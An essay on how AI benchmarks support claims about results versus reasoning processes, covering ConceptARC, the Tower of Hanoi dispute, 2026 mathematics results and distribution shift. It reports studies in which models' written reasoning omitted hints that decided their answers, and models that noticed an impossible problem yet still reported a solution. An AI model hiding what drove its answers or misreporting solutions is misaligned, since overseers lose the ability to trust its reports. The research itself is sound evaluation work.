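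They conclude that the model had overfitted to digits, that is, adapted too closely to the usual format. This is likely, but the symbols may also be harder to process for a more mundane reason, such as how the software splits them into tokens. A tester could separate the two explanations by keeping the digits but shuffling which color each one stands for. This would disrupt a rule like "choose the largest digit" without making the text less familiar. In either case, the drop undermines a claim that GPT-5.2 solves these puzzles equally well however they are written, which is a claim about results.

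Some changes to a benchmark item are so trivial that a different answer undermines almost any claim based on the score. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg (2025) relabeled the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Many of the GPT models' apparent moral preferences reversed. It hardly matters here whether a moral preference is defined by choices or by deliberation, because the models had no stable pattern of choices to explain.

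Errors can also give clues about the process, though they often fit more than one explanation. On text puzzles about counting, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. On puzzles about cleaning up a noisy picture, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. Beger and colleagues suggest that models have trouble producing large, complex grids, since the answer to a counting puzzle is often a single row, while a cleaned-up picture has to reproduce most of the original. That would be a problem with output rather than abstraction. But in the cleaning puzzles, 52% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended, one of the highest shares for any type of puzzle, so the models seem to have had trouble with the concept as well.

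Different items for the same concept can even reverse the pattern. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts and tested newer open-weight models on them. Counting was among the hardest concepts, and the best model solved only 33% of the test grids. Puzzles that share a label like "counting" can evidently differ in difficulty, so testers should be careful about saying that a model has or lacks the concept.

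Mondorf and colleagues also gave each task ten test grids instead of three, because a model that relies on an accidental feature of the examples is more likely to fail at least one of ten. Their best model solved 63.5% of the grids, but each model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the tasks. This is a sign, as they say, that models struggle to solve tasks consistently. But the models may have found the right rule in more tasks than that, because occasional slips are enough to fail many ten-grid tasks, as with the items made up of ten additions in the section on measuring abilities. Distinguishing a wrong rule from errors in applying the right one would require checking whether the errors fall on grids where a particular wrong rule gives a different answer.

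### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this can be an incomplete record of the process that produced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than the reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

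This is strong evidence that the written reasoning of those two models could leave out something that decided the answer, but it is weaker evidence about written reasoning in general. That is because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, but may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the intermediate steps. The percentages also apply only to models from early 2025. The method will still work on later models, because a tester can always plant a cause, confirm that it affects the answer and look for it in the text.

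The models in the ConceptARC study gave their rules as part of the answer, not while working it out. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it. On text puzzles, it did in 98% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and they consider the rules reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning. The check rules out explanations that are unrelated to the grid. But a rule can match the grid either because the model used it to produce the grid or because the model found a rule that would fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 also matched its answer of 95, but it was false.

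The rules also varied from run to run. When the researchers gave each model the same 48 grids three times, a rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The overall share of rules in each category hardly changed, so the study supports statements about how often a model uses unintended rules, but not about how it solves one puzzle. The human raters also disagreed somewhat, with pairs of raters agreeing 85% of the time on a sample of 192 rules.

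### Measurements inside the model

Measuring a model's internal activity avoids the problem of false explanations. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' internal representations of the puzzles form clear groups. These groups mostly follow the operation a puzzle requires, such as recoloring, removing or moving an object, and follow the benchmark's concepts less closely. For example, the representations of two puzzles that involve moving objects are often close together even if one puzzle is about order and the other is about inside and outside.

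A memorized list of answers would give no reason to expect this result, so it is some evidence that the models represent something general. It also suggests that their categories aren't quite the ones the designers had in mind. However, finding a pattern inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. To support a claim about how the models produce their answers, researchers would have to alter a representation, such as the one for "move", and see whether the model then moves the wrong object or recolors an object instead of moving it. Kantamneni and Tegmark's study of addition included this kind of test.

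### What published benchmarks report

Few benchmarks come with this much evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 35% of them compare the benchmark with others on similar phenomena, 32% compare models with people, and 31% compare the test with a more realistic setting. Only 16% use statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. About 27% rely at least partly on convenience sampling, choosing items because they were easy to get.

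These gaps weaken both kinds of claim. Someone who wants to know how often a model will solve problems of a certain kind needs a representative sample and a margin of error, but not a theory of reasoning. Many benchmarks don't meet those standards well enough to properly support even this modest claim. The claim about reasoning also needs evidence about the process. The review's categories required some judgment, since two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately (.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

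Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same safety concept, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often ranked models quite differently. They analyzed 48 of 56 benchmarks, leaving out eight that were too easy or too sensitive to formatting. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, three concepts they could study in several scoring formats, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (standardized effects of .275 and .138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by another language model and all others, the effect of format rose to .526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

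Format and concept are hard to separate completely here, because some concepts are mostly tested in one format. But a multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked the models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other refusal benchmarks, which is hard to explain if the refusal benchmarks all measure refusal. Similarly, the gender and race versions of one bias benchmark agreed better with each other than two gender benchmarks did. Interpreting a score on a gender benchmark as "gender bias" assumes that format makes little difference, which is probably the first assumption Kane would want tested.

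One item in a bias benchmark reads: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. This may explain why the benchmark's scores agree closely with those of reasoning tests, as the first section mentioned. The problem is visible in a single item and a few wrong answers, but not in total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore argues that anyone who publishes a benchmark result should also publish the items, the test conditions and each model's answers. Its archive already holds over 10.7 million answers from 444 models. Such data would let outsiders look for leaked items and study errors, but the strongest process claims would still need new experiments.

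### An attempt to score the process directly

One could try to score the process itself instead of collecting evidence about the process behind a score. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) describes an instrument that aims to do this. A language model, DeepSeek-Chat V3, reads another model's response to a decision scenario and rates it from 1 to 5 on 54 items. The items form nine scales of six items each, with names such as cognitive load, memory integration and processing efficiency.

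The researchers revised the items repeatedly and tested each version on about 1,800 to 2,200 new responses. Some early items were badly wrong. For example, models lost points on one scale for not using tools when the experiment had given them none. In the final version, the items within each scale agree well with one another, with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that can reach 1, ranging from .77 to .92. A statistical model with a single underlying factor fits eight of the nine scales acceptably on one common index. On another index, none of the scales meets the usual cutoff, which Doleh and colleagues attribute to that index's behavior with small statistical models. One item, about whether confidence matches the evidence, never fitted its scale properly.

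These are real improvements, but they support the easiest part of the interpretive argument. The instrument's users also have to assume that the text of a response reveals how the model produced it, because the rating model receives only text. If the column adder and the table system from the first section both printed the same working, they would get the same marks for everything, including reasoning economy. After the hint experiment, the assumption that text reveals process most needs testing, and consistency between items can't test it.

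Consistency may also come from the rater. A single model scores all six items of a scale for the same response, so a favorable overall judgment may raise all six scores. Human raters do this too, and psychologists call it the halo effect. Revising items until they agree would not remove the effect and might favor items that show it. Average ratings also rose with the difficulty of the scenario, from 4.12 for simple ones to 4.48 for complex ones. Doleh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instrument responds to complexity, but it could equally mean that the rater gives higher scores to the more elaborate answers that complex scenarios call for.

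The researchers limit their claim to how the instrument behaves when an AI does the rating. On that reading, it measures qualities of written responses, such as how well a response breaks down a problem or qualifies its claims. Those qualities are results in their own right, because someone who has to read the responses may care about them. To justify naming the scales after processes, the researchers could plant a known cause, as in the hint experiment, and check whether the ratings change when the process changes but the quality of the writing doesn't.

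## The dispute over whether language models reason

People who disagree about whether language models reason often accept the same test results. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that several models could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with five disks but not with ten. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that this made it very unlikely that such models would lead to AI as generally capable as people. The programmer Simon Willison answered that the models were already useful to him whether or not they could solve the puzzle. Both can be right, because Marcus's question about what kind of system the models are is separate from whether they are useful to Willison.

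### Four definitions of reasoning

The most permissive definition counts a system as reasoning if it solves problems that take several steps. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, includes this in its account of how researchers usually understand the term, and adds that they often judge reasoning from a model's behavior. This is an outcome definition, so repeated failure on such problems under fair conditions counts against a model.

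Other researchers reserve the word "reasoning" for applying rules regardless of content. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), another survey, defines formal reasoning as "explicit, rule-based manipulation of symbols". The premises "all birds can fly" and "penguins are birds" entail that penguins can fly, just as "all blickets are red" and "daxes are blickets" entail that daxes are red. If a model accepts the argument about daxes but rejects the one about penguins because penguins can't fly, that counts against it. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (2026), a study of such arguments, cites a 2026 competition on separating the influence of content from formal reasoning. People often make the same mistake, so a strict version of this definition would exclude many of them too. The survey avoids that result by also recognizing informal reasoning, which relies on intuition and rules of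 thumb.

A definition can also require valid steps on the way to the answer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as producing a sequence of steps that obey the problem's rules, stay consistent with one another and lead to the goal. A right answer that follows an illegal step doesn't count. A stricter definition requires that the steps a model writes produce its answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), partly by inserting a mistake into a model's written reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably didn't produce it.

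Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) define logical reasoning in *GSM-Symbolic* as the process of using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. They want to exclude memorized solutions, and they connect the definition with the ability to apply known steps to larger problems. Under this definition, it counts against a model if its accuracy falls sharply when a problem gets longer or takes an unfamiliar form. The fall must be larger than ordinary slips would cause, since a longer problem gives more chances for error.

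A chess program meets some of these definitions but not others. It solves problems many moves deep by applying explicit rules, but it doesn't write out any reasoning, and it cannot adapt if someone changes how the knight moves. People who agree on all this can still disagree about whether the program reasons.

### Altered word problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on altered versions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled in each template 50 times, changing the names and numbers but not the steps of the solution. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the original problems, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For some models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. One explanation the researchers give is that the original problems had leaked into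 the training data.

GSM-Symbolic also emphasizes how much scores varied across 50 versions of a 100-question test. The best and worst scores of one model, Gemma2-9B, differed by more than 12 percentage points. This variation shows that the models were unreliable, which their average scores already showed, but it isn't separate evidence about how they worked. The paper states that nobody would expect such variation from a student who really understood the mathematics. However, if a student made careless mistakes at random on a fifth of all questions, her best and worst scores on 50 such tests would typically differ by about 18 points.

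Accuracy also fell when Mirzadeh and colleagues added conditions to a problem, such as a second discount on a phone call, and it fell faster with each addition. If the errors were random slips, equally likely at every step, each new step would reduce accuracy slightly less than the one before. However, the later conditions may have added more steps or harder ones, and the researchers acknowledge that one condition doesn't always mean one step.

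Their most famous experiment added a remark to each problem that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. All the models did worse on such problems, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell the most, by about 65%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark often didn't help. These wrong answers count against the models under any definition of reasoning that covers problems with irrelevant details. They also suggest that the models had learned to turn certain phrases into certain operations.

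The percentages describe models more than two years old. Models have since become far better at mathematics, and the best ones probably no longer subtract the small kiwis. But irrelevant features still affect some newer models. GPT-5.2 did worse on grid puzzles when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) moved from word problems to puzzles because they could make a puzzle harder one piece at a time and check every move with a simulator. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. They also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answer directly. Each model had 25 attempts at each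 size of puzzle and had to list every move.

The table shows roughly where accuracy fell to about zero. The exact size varied from model to model.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution | Point of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
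| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

On the easiest puzzles, the models that answered directly did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on hard ones. As puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of room left. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize. In TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test*, Mirzadeh, one of the study's leaders, described this as a fault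 in the process: "Their process is not logical and intelligent."

The Tower of Hanoi results are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so accuracy can collapse even if the model's method never changes. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

P(success) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model that is right on 99% of moves would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. At the same error rate per move, it would solve about 3% of the nine-disk puzzles, the size at which Shojaee and colleagues say it collapsed. They found that the collapse remained when they removed the randomness from R1's choice of words, but a model can make mistakes without randomness.

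They also point out that Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, yet got past move 100 with ten, and suggest that its method was inconsistent. But with a constant error rate of 1% per move, about 40% of runs would go wrong in the first 50 moves and 37% would get past move 100, so a few such runs are weak evidence of an inconsistent method.

Occasional slips can't explain the failures on the shorter puzzles. To fail nearly every River Crossing puzzle of 11 moves, a model would have to get at least one move in four wrong. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seldom seen larger versions of River Crossing solved, because the web has few examples. These failures are the best evidence in the paper that the models depended on familiar solutions.

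### Output limits, impossible puzzles and code

Marcus acknowledged that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which weakens the argument. He answered that people invented computers to do such things for them. That is a reasonable standard for a machine, but failing it doesn't show that the models reason less well than people.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, made three main objections. One was that some answers were too long for the models to write out. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can write out the 4,095 moves of the twelve-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of the thirteen-disk one. Lawsen acknowledged that accuracy collapsed well before this limit and argued that models had chosen to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid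 making this too long".

This objection concerns both results and process. A user who needs the full list of moves doesn't get it, whatever the reason. But if a model stops only because the list is long, its failure doesn't show that it lacked a method. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made illegal moves long before the end, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Their reply is convincing for the runs that contained illegal moves, because making an illegal move is different from cutting the list short. They also removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks from the paper.

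Lawsen's strongest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models as failing these puzzles. This is an error on any definition of reasoning, because no process could have produced a right answer. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles and pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs. It would be worth including impossible puzzles on purpose and giving credit for recognizing them, since *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes models that notice the impossibility and still report a solution. In the paper's two main comparisons of an older and a newer model, the newer one rejected more of the impossible problems.

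Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials for a precise figure. The models succeeded if the task is to provide a way to get the solution and the rules allow code. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to assess the reasoning process, "rather than merely achieving correct final answers". They compared a model that uses code to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. They added that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one wouldn't show that the model had worked anything out.

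Allowing tools still makes a large difference to scores. On *The Endless Exam* (2026), a set of 69 mathematical construction problems, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.81 without tools and 180.06 with code and web access. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, chose a plain setup without tools because they thought it would make weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* contrasts this with commercial developers' practice of adapting the setup to each model. Both setups measure results, but under different conditions.

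The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that puzzles may be a poor test of models trained on mathematics and programming. His objection concerns results, because it depends on whether success on puzzles predicts success on other tasks. He also wasn't surprised that giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, because they had seen it many times in training. But if the models had already learned the algorithm and still made illegal moves, they had trouble carrying it out, which is what Shojaee and colleagues claim.

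To show that the problem was general, Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm for Checker Jumping, and again it didn't help. That algorithm consists only of trying every legal move and backing up from dead ends. The models still have to do the whole search, so this experiment doesn't test whether they can follow a known solution.

### Later reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the only problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no sign that answers were cut off in its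 own tests of the puzzle.

On River Crossing, by contrast, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles and found that Gemini could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which requires up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The difficulty therefore came from how few sequences of moves worked, not from how long they were. The result shows that Apple's findings on River Crossing don't apply to every reasoning model of 2025.

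Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, asks a model for a single move, starting afresh each time, and throws away replies that look unreliable. It repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

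p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A model that is right 99% of the time would rarely get beyond a few hundred moves alone. If a move must lead by four votes to be chosen, the system would choose a wrong one about once in 100 million moves and would complete the whole problem about 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without long reasoning were good enough. They leave open whether this is reasoning. The complete system solves a problem with over a million steps, but people decided how to divide it up, and each call to a model only has to produce one move.

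Utsho and colleagues tested six newer models on nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. All six models solved the Tower of Hanoi at the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved it at the fourth. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved the easiest Sudoku, and no model solved a harder one, yet GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level. Since a Sudoku is easy to rewrite as a logic problem of that kind, the models may have failed partly because they had to read and write the grid as a string of 81 characters.

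Although Utsho and colleagues define reasoning by its steps, they score only the final output. In the Tower of Hanoi, the output is the list of steps, so checking it also checks whether the steps are valid. In Sudoku, they check only the finished grid, which could be right even if the model guessed.

The same problems of interpretation occur in much more recent work. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated experiments from November, one model's success rate at finding marked items by testing them in groups fell from 96% to 6% when the task required a longer memory. A limit on response length had cut short 27% of that model's decisions, so the results can't distinguish faulty reasoning from too little space to respond.

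### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of its hardest level, Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

AI models have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of that space, other than zero alone, into itself. Claude constructs an operator that doesn't, and proof-checking software has verified a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence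 solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) by Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

If reasoning means solving problems that take several steps, these results show that the model reasons. A proof consists of steps that depend on one another, and the software confirmed that each one follows. The model can't have looked up the answer, since nobody had found it. Block's stored-table machine could have produced the proof only if its programmers already knew it.

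Models are still far from solving most open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one and found a counterexample to another, while the other four models resolved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third, but that result didn't count because the attempt cost $405, above the $300 limit. Under a multi-step definition of reasoning, the low success rate is evidence about how many problems a model can solve at a given price, not about whether it can reason at all.

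If reasoning means applying rules regardless of content, the proofs are good but incomplete evidence that models reason. A formally verified proof follows the rules of logic whatever its symbols stand for. But the model may have found it partly through associations between familiar ideas, as mathematicians often do, and it might still reject the argument about penguins.

The proofs also meet the definition that Utsho and colleagues use, because valid steps lead from the assumptions to the theorem. But they don't show that the model found the theorem by those steps, since a published proof normally leaves out the dead ends and puts the argument in a convenient order, whoever wrote it. To find out whether the model's written reasoning led it to the proof, a researcher would have to alter that reasoning and see whether the proof changes.

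Under Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition, an open problem is a novel goal, so solving one is strong evidence that a model does more than reproduce solutions it has seen. But a model could solve one famous problem and fail on another that needs the same method at greater length. To show that the model generalizes to longer problems, researchers would need to measure its success rate on many new problems of increasing size.

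### Words and predictions

Part of the dispute is about what "reasoning" means. Two researchers could agree about which problems a model solves, which changes make it fail, and how its internal parts contribute to its answers, yet still disagree about whether it reasons. No experiment could settle that disagreement, because they would differ only in how they define the word.

Some sceptical arguments can be read as either verbal or empirical. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that when models occasionally do better than people, this doesn't prove genuine reasoning and is often a sign of overfitting to common patterns. If this means models will fail on problems without a common pattern, the solution of the invariant subspace problem counts against it. The paper also describes language models' inference as purely statistical. If that alone rules out genuine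 reasoning, no test result could change the conclusion.

Even a choice that is only about words can mislead people. Freiesleben warns that when people hear that a model can reason, they expect it to have the related abilities a person would have. For example, a company that reads about a model's proofs might trust it to follow a 300-step safety procedure, even though the model may never have been tested on that task.

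The empirical part of the dispute is about whether models carry out general procedures or rely on solutions to familiar problems. Most models probably do some of both. The two possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Change | If the model carries out a general procedure | If it relies on familiar solutions |
|---|---|---|
| A larger version of the same puzzle | The rate of errors per move stays about the same | The rate rises at sizes that seldom appear in training texts |
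| New content, same rules | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls, especially with unusual content |
| Extra training on one puzzle | The model also gets better at puzzles that need the same procedure | The model gets better only at that puzzle and close copies |

Utsho and colleagues propose a different test, based on problem size. As problems grow, they expect accuracy to decline gradually if a model reasons by an algorithm and to collapse abruptly if it matches patterns. But they also give a formula for accumulated errors that they say implies a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. An abrupt collapse therefore fits both explanations, and the error rate per move would be more informative. On that measure, R1's results with eight and nine disks look like the product of a steady procedure with occasional errors, while the early failures on River Crossing seem to come from a lack of familiar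 solutions.

The evidence on new content also varies by model. Changing the numbers in word problems clearly lowered some models' scores in 2024 but hardly affected GPT-4o's. Such results can be hard to interpret, as the dispute over analogies in an altered alphabet shows, because the change may also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to the rule.

There is less evidence about training. Utsho and colleagues report that gains on one kind of puzzle don't carry over to others, but they compared six existing models, which differ in many ways. To test the prediction, someone would have to train a single model on one puzzle and measure how its scores on the others change.

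Researchers can also investigate where a long solution goes wrong. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and asks them to write down each move and the position that results from it. This separates choosing the wrong move from choosing the right move but losing track of the position. If nearly all the errors come from losing track, supplying the correct position before every move should prevent most of them. If the model still chooses wrong moves, it has trouble following the strategy even with the correct position in front of it.

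## Whether predicting performance on new kinds of input requires knowing the process

People who disagree about whether a model reasons may still all want to know how it will do on inputs nobody has tried. The shopkeeper in the first section might have been able to predict how her till would handle an unusual order without knowing that it used a table.

### An adder with one weakness

The argument for needing to know the process is that two systems can give the same answers to every question on a test but different answers to other questions. Their scores are equal, so the scores can't show where the systems will differ. Knowing their processes would show this, because a system's process determines what it does with any input.

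Suppose a system adds pairs of six-digit numbers in which every digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. It gets every sum right unless all six columns carry, as in 758,463 + 364,859, and it gets all of those wrong. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so the units column carries with probability .45. If it does, the next column receives a 1, so its own digits only have to add up to 9, which 55 of the 100 pairs do. The same holds for the other four columns. The chance that all six carry is therefore

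.45 × .55⁵ ≈ .0226

The system scores about 97.7% on a large random test and 0% on a test that contains only all-carry sums. A second system that errs at random on 2.3% of sums, whatever the digits, would score about 97.7% on both tests. Nobody could predict this difference from the two systems' scores on the random test. A short random test might not reveal the first system's weakness, since 100 random sums have a 10% chance of including no all-carry sum.

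This shows that the old score isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the missing information has to be about the process. Someone who tried a few sums in which every column carries would discover the weakness without knowing anything about how the system works.

### How much a score guarantees

A score also limits how badly a system can do on new inputs, whatever its process. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the old test, q(x) its probability among the new inputs, and e(x) the chance that the system gets it wrong. Let R be the largest value of q(x)/p(x), which is how many times more common an input can become. Then

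new error = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) e(x) ≤ R × Σ p(x) e(x) = R × old error

If every new input is an all-carry sum, each of these sums is 1/0.0226, or about 44, times as common as before. The bound on the error is the old error of 2.26% multiplied by the same factor, or 100%. The adder reaches this bound because it gets all the new sums wrong, so no tighter bound could hold for every system with the same score.

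The bound is more useful when the inputs change less. If no sum becomes more than twice as common, the adder's error can't exceed 4.5%. But if the new inputs include any that could not have appeared in the old test, such as seven-digit numbers, R is infinite and the old score sets no limit on the new error.

A system with a perfect test score may still make mistakes later. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. After 300 right answers in a row, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on such inputs is at most 1%. For all-carry sums, the limit is 44 times higher, so the same 300 answers allow 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 44%.

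### Testing the new inputs directly

The simplest alternative to studying the process is to test the system on the new inputs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this for CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the computational results of published papers. The original tasks come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. After agents came close to the maximum score, the researchers added a separate set of 19 tasks from other fields. They also wrote ten new tasks of the original kind. They warn that developers may have adapted their agents' prompts and time limits to a fixed benchmark.

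A direct test needs no theory of how the agents work, but with only 19 tasks, an agent that solved all of them could still have a failure rate of up to about 15% on tasks of that kind. Testing also requires someone to obtain the new inputs in advance and know the right answers.

Knowing how a model works may not help if the failure comes from another part of the system. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in an application's draft memos. A fifth of the final memos could still contain a serious defect, because the application may fail to retrieve an important precedent even when it invents no citations. Someone who perfectly understood how the model reads a text wouldn't know about these defects, but would almost certainly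 find them by checking a hundred finished memos.

### Predicting from the scores of other models

Testers can sometimes predict a model's score on new inputs from how other models did on them. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image-recognition and related models. They tested each model on familiar inputs, meaning new examples from the same source as its training data, and on inputs from a different source. Researchers call such a difference between sources a distribution shift. Most models did worse after the shift, but by a predictable amount. The relation was close to

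Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new inputs) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar inputs)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% is a larger step than one from 50% to 51%. If a were 0 and b were 0.7, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar inputs would score about 76% on the new ones, and a model with 97.7% would score about 92%.

The table shows how much of the variation between models such a line explained for several shifts.

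| Familiar inputs | New inputs | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Small photos of ten kinds of object | A new collection made in nearly the same way | 99.7% |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 98.4% |
| Animal photos from some automatic cameras | Photos from other cameras (models first trained on a broader set of images) | 88.1% |
| The same animal photos | Photos from other cameras (models trained only on the animal photos) | 53.6% |
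| Small photos of ten kinds of object | The same photos with random noise added | 44% |

For the small photos, the same line fit the results of both neural networks and much simpler methods, including one that labels a picture by finding the most similar pictures in its training data. Because these systems work in very different ways, this is strong evidence that a tester can sometimes predict results without knowing the process.

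The regularity is much more precise than the general bounds mathematicians had proved. Miller and colleagues point out that one such bound only limits the change in accuracy to the distance between the two sets of inputs. All-carry sums make up 2.3% of the random test and 100% of the new one, a distance of 97.7 percentage points, and the adder's accuracy falls by exactly that much, the most the bound allows.

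However, fitting the line requires other models' results on the new inputs. The line can save a tester from running every model, but it can't predict results on inputs that no model has tried. The predictions in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* have the same limit, but those from Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings don't.

### When the line breaks

On one of the datasets that Miller and colleagues tested, the line relating accuracy on familiar inputs to accuracy on new ones fit very poorly. The models had to recognize tumors in tissue images, and the new images came from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the differences.

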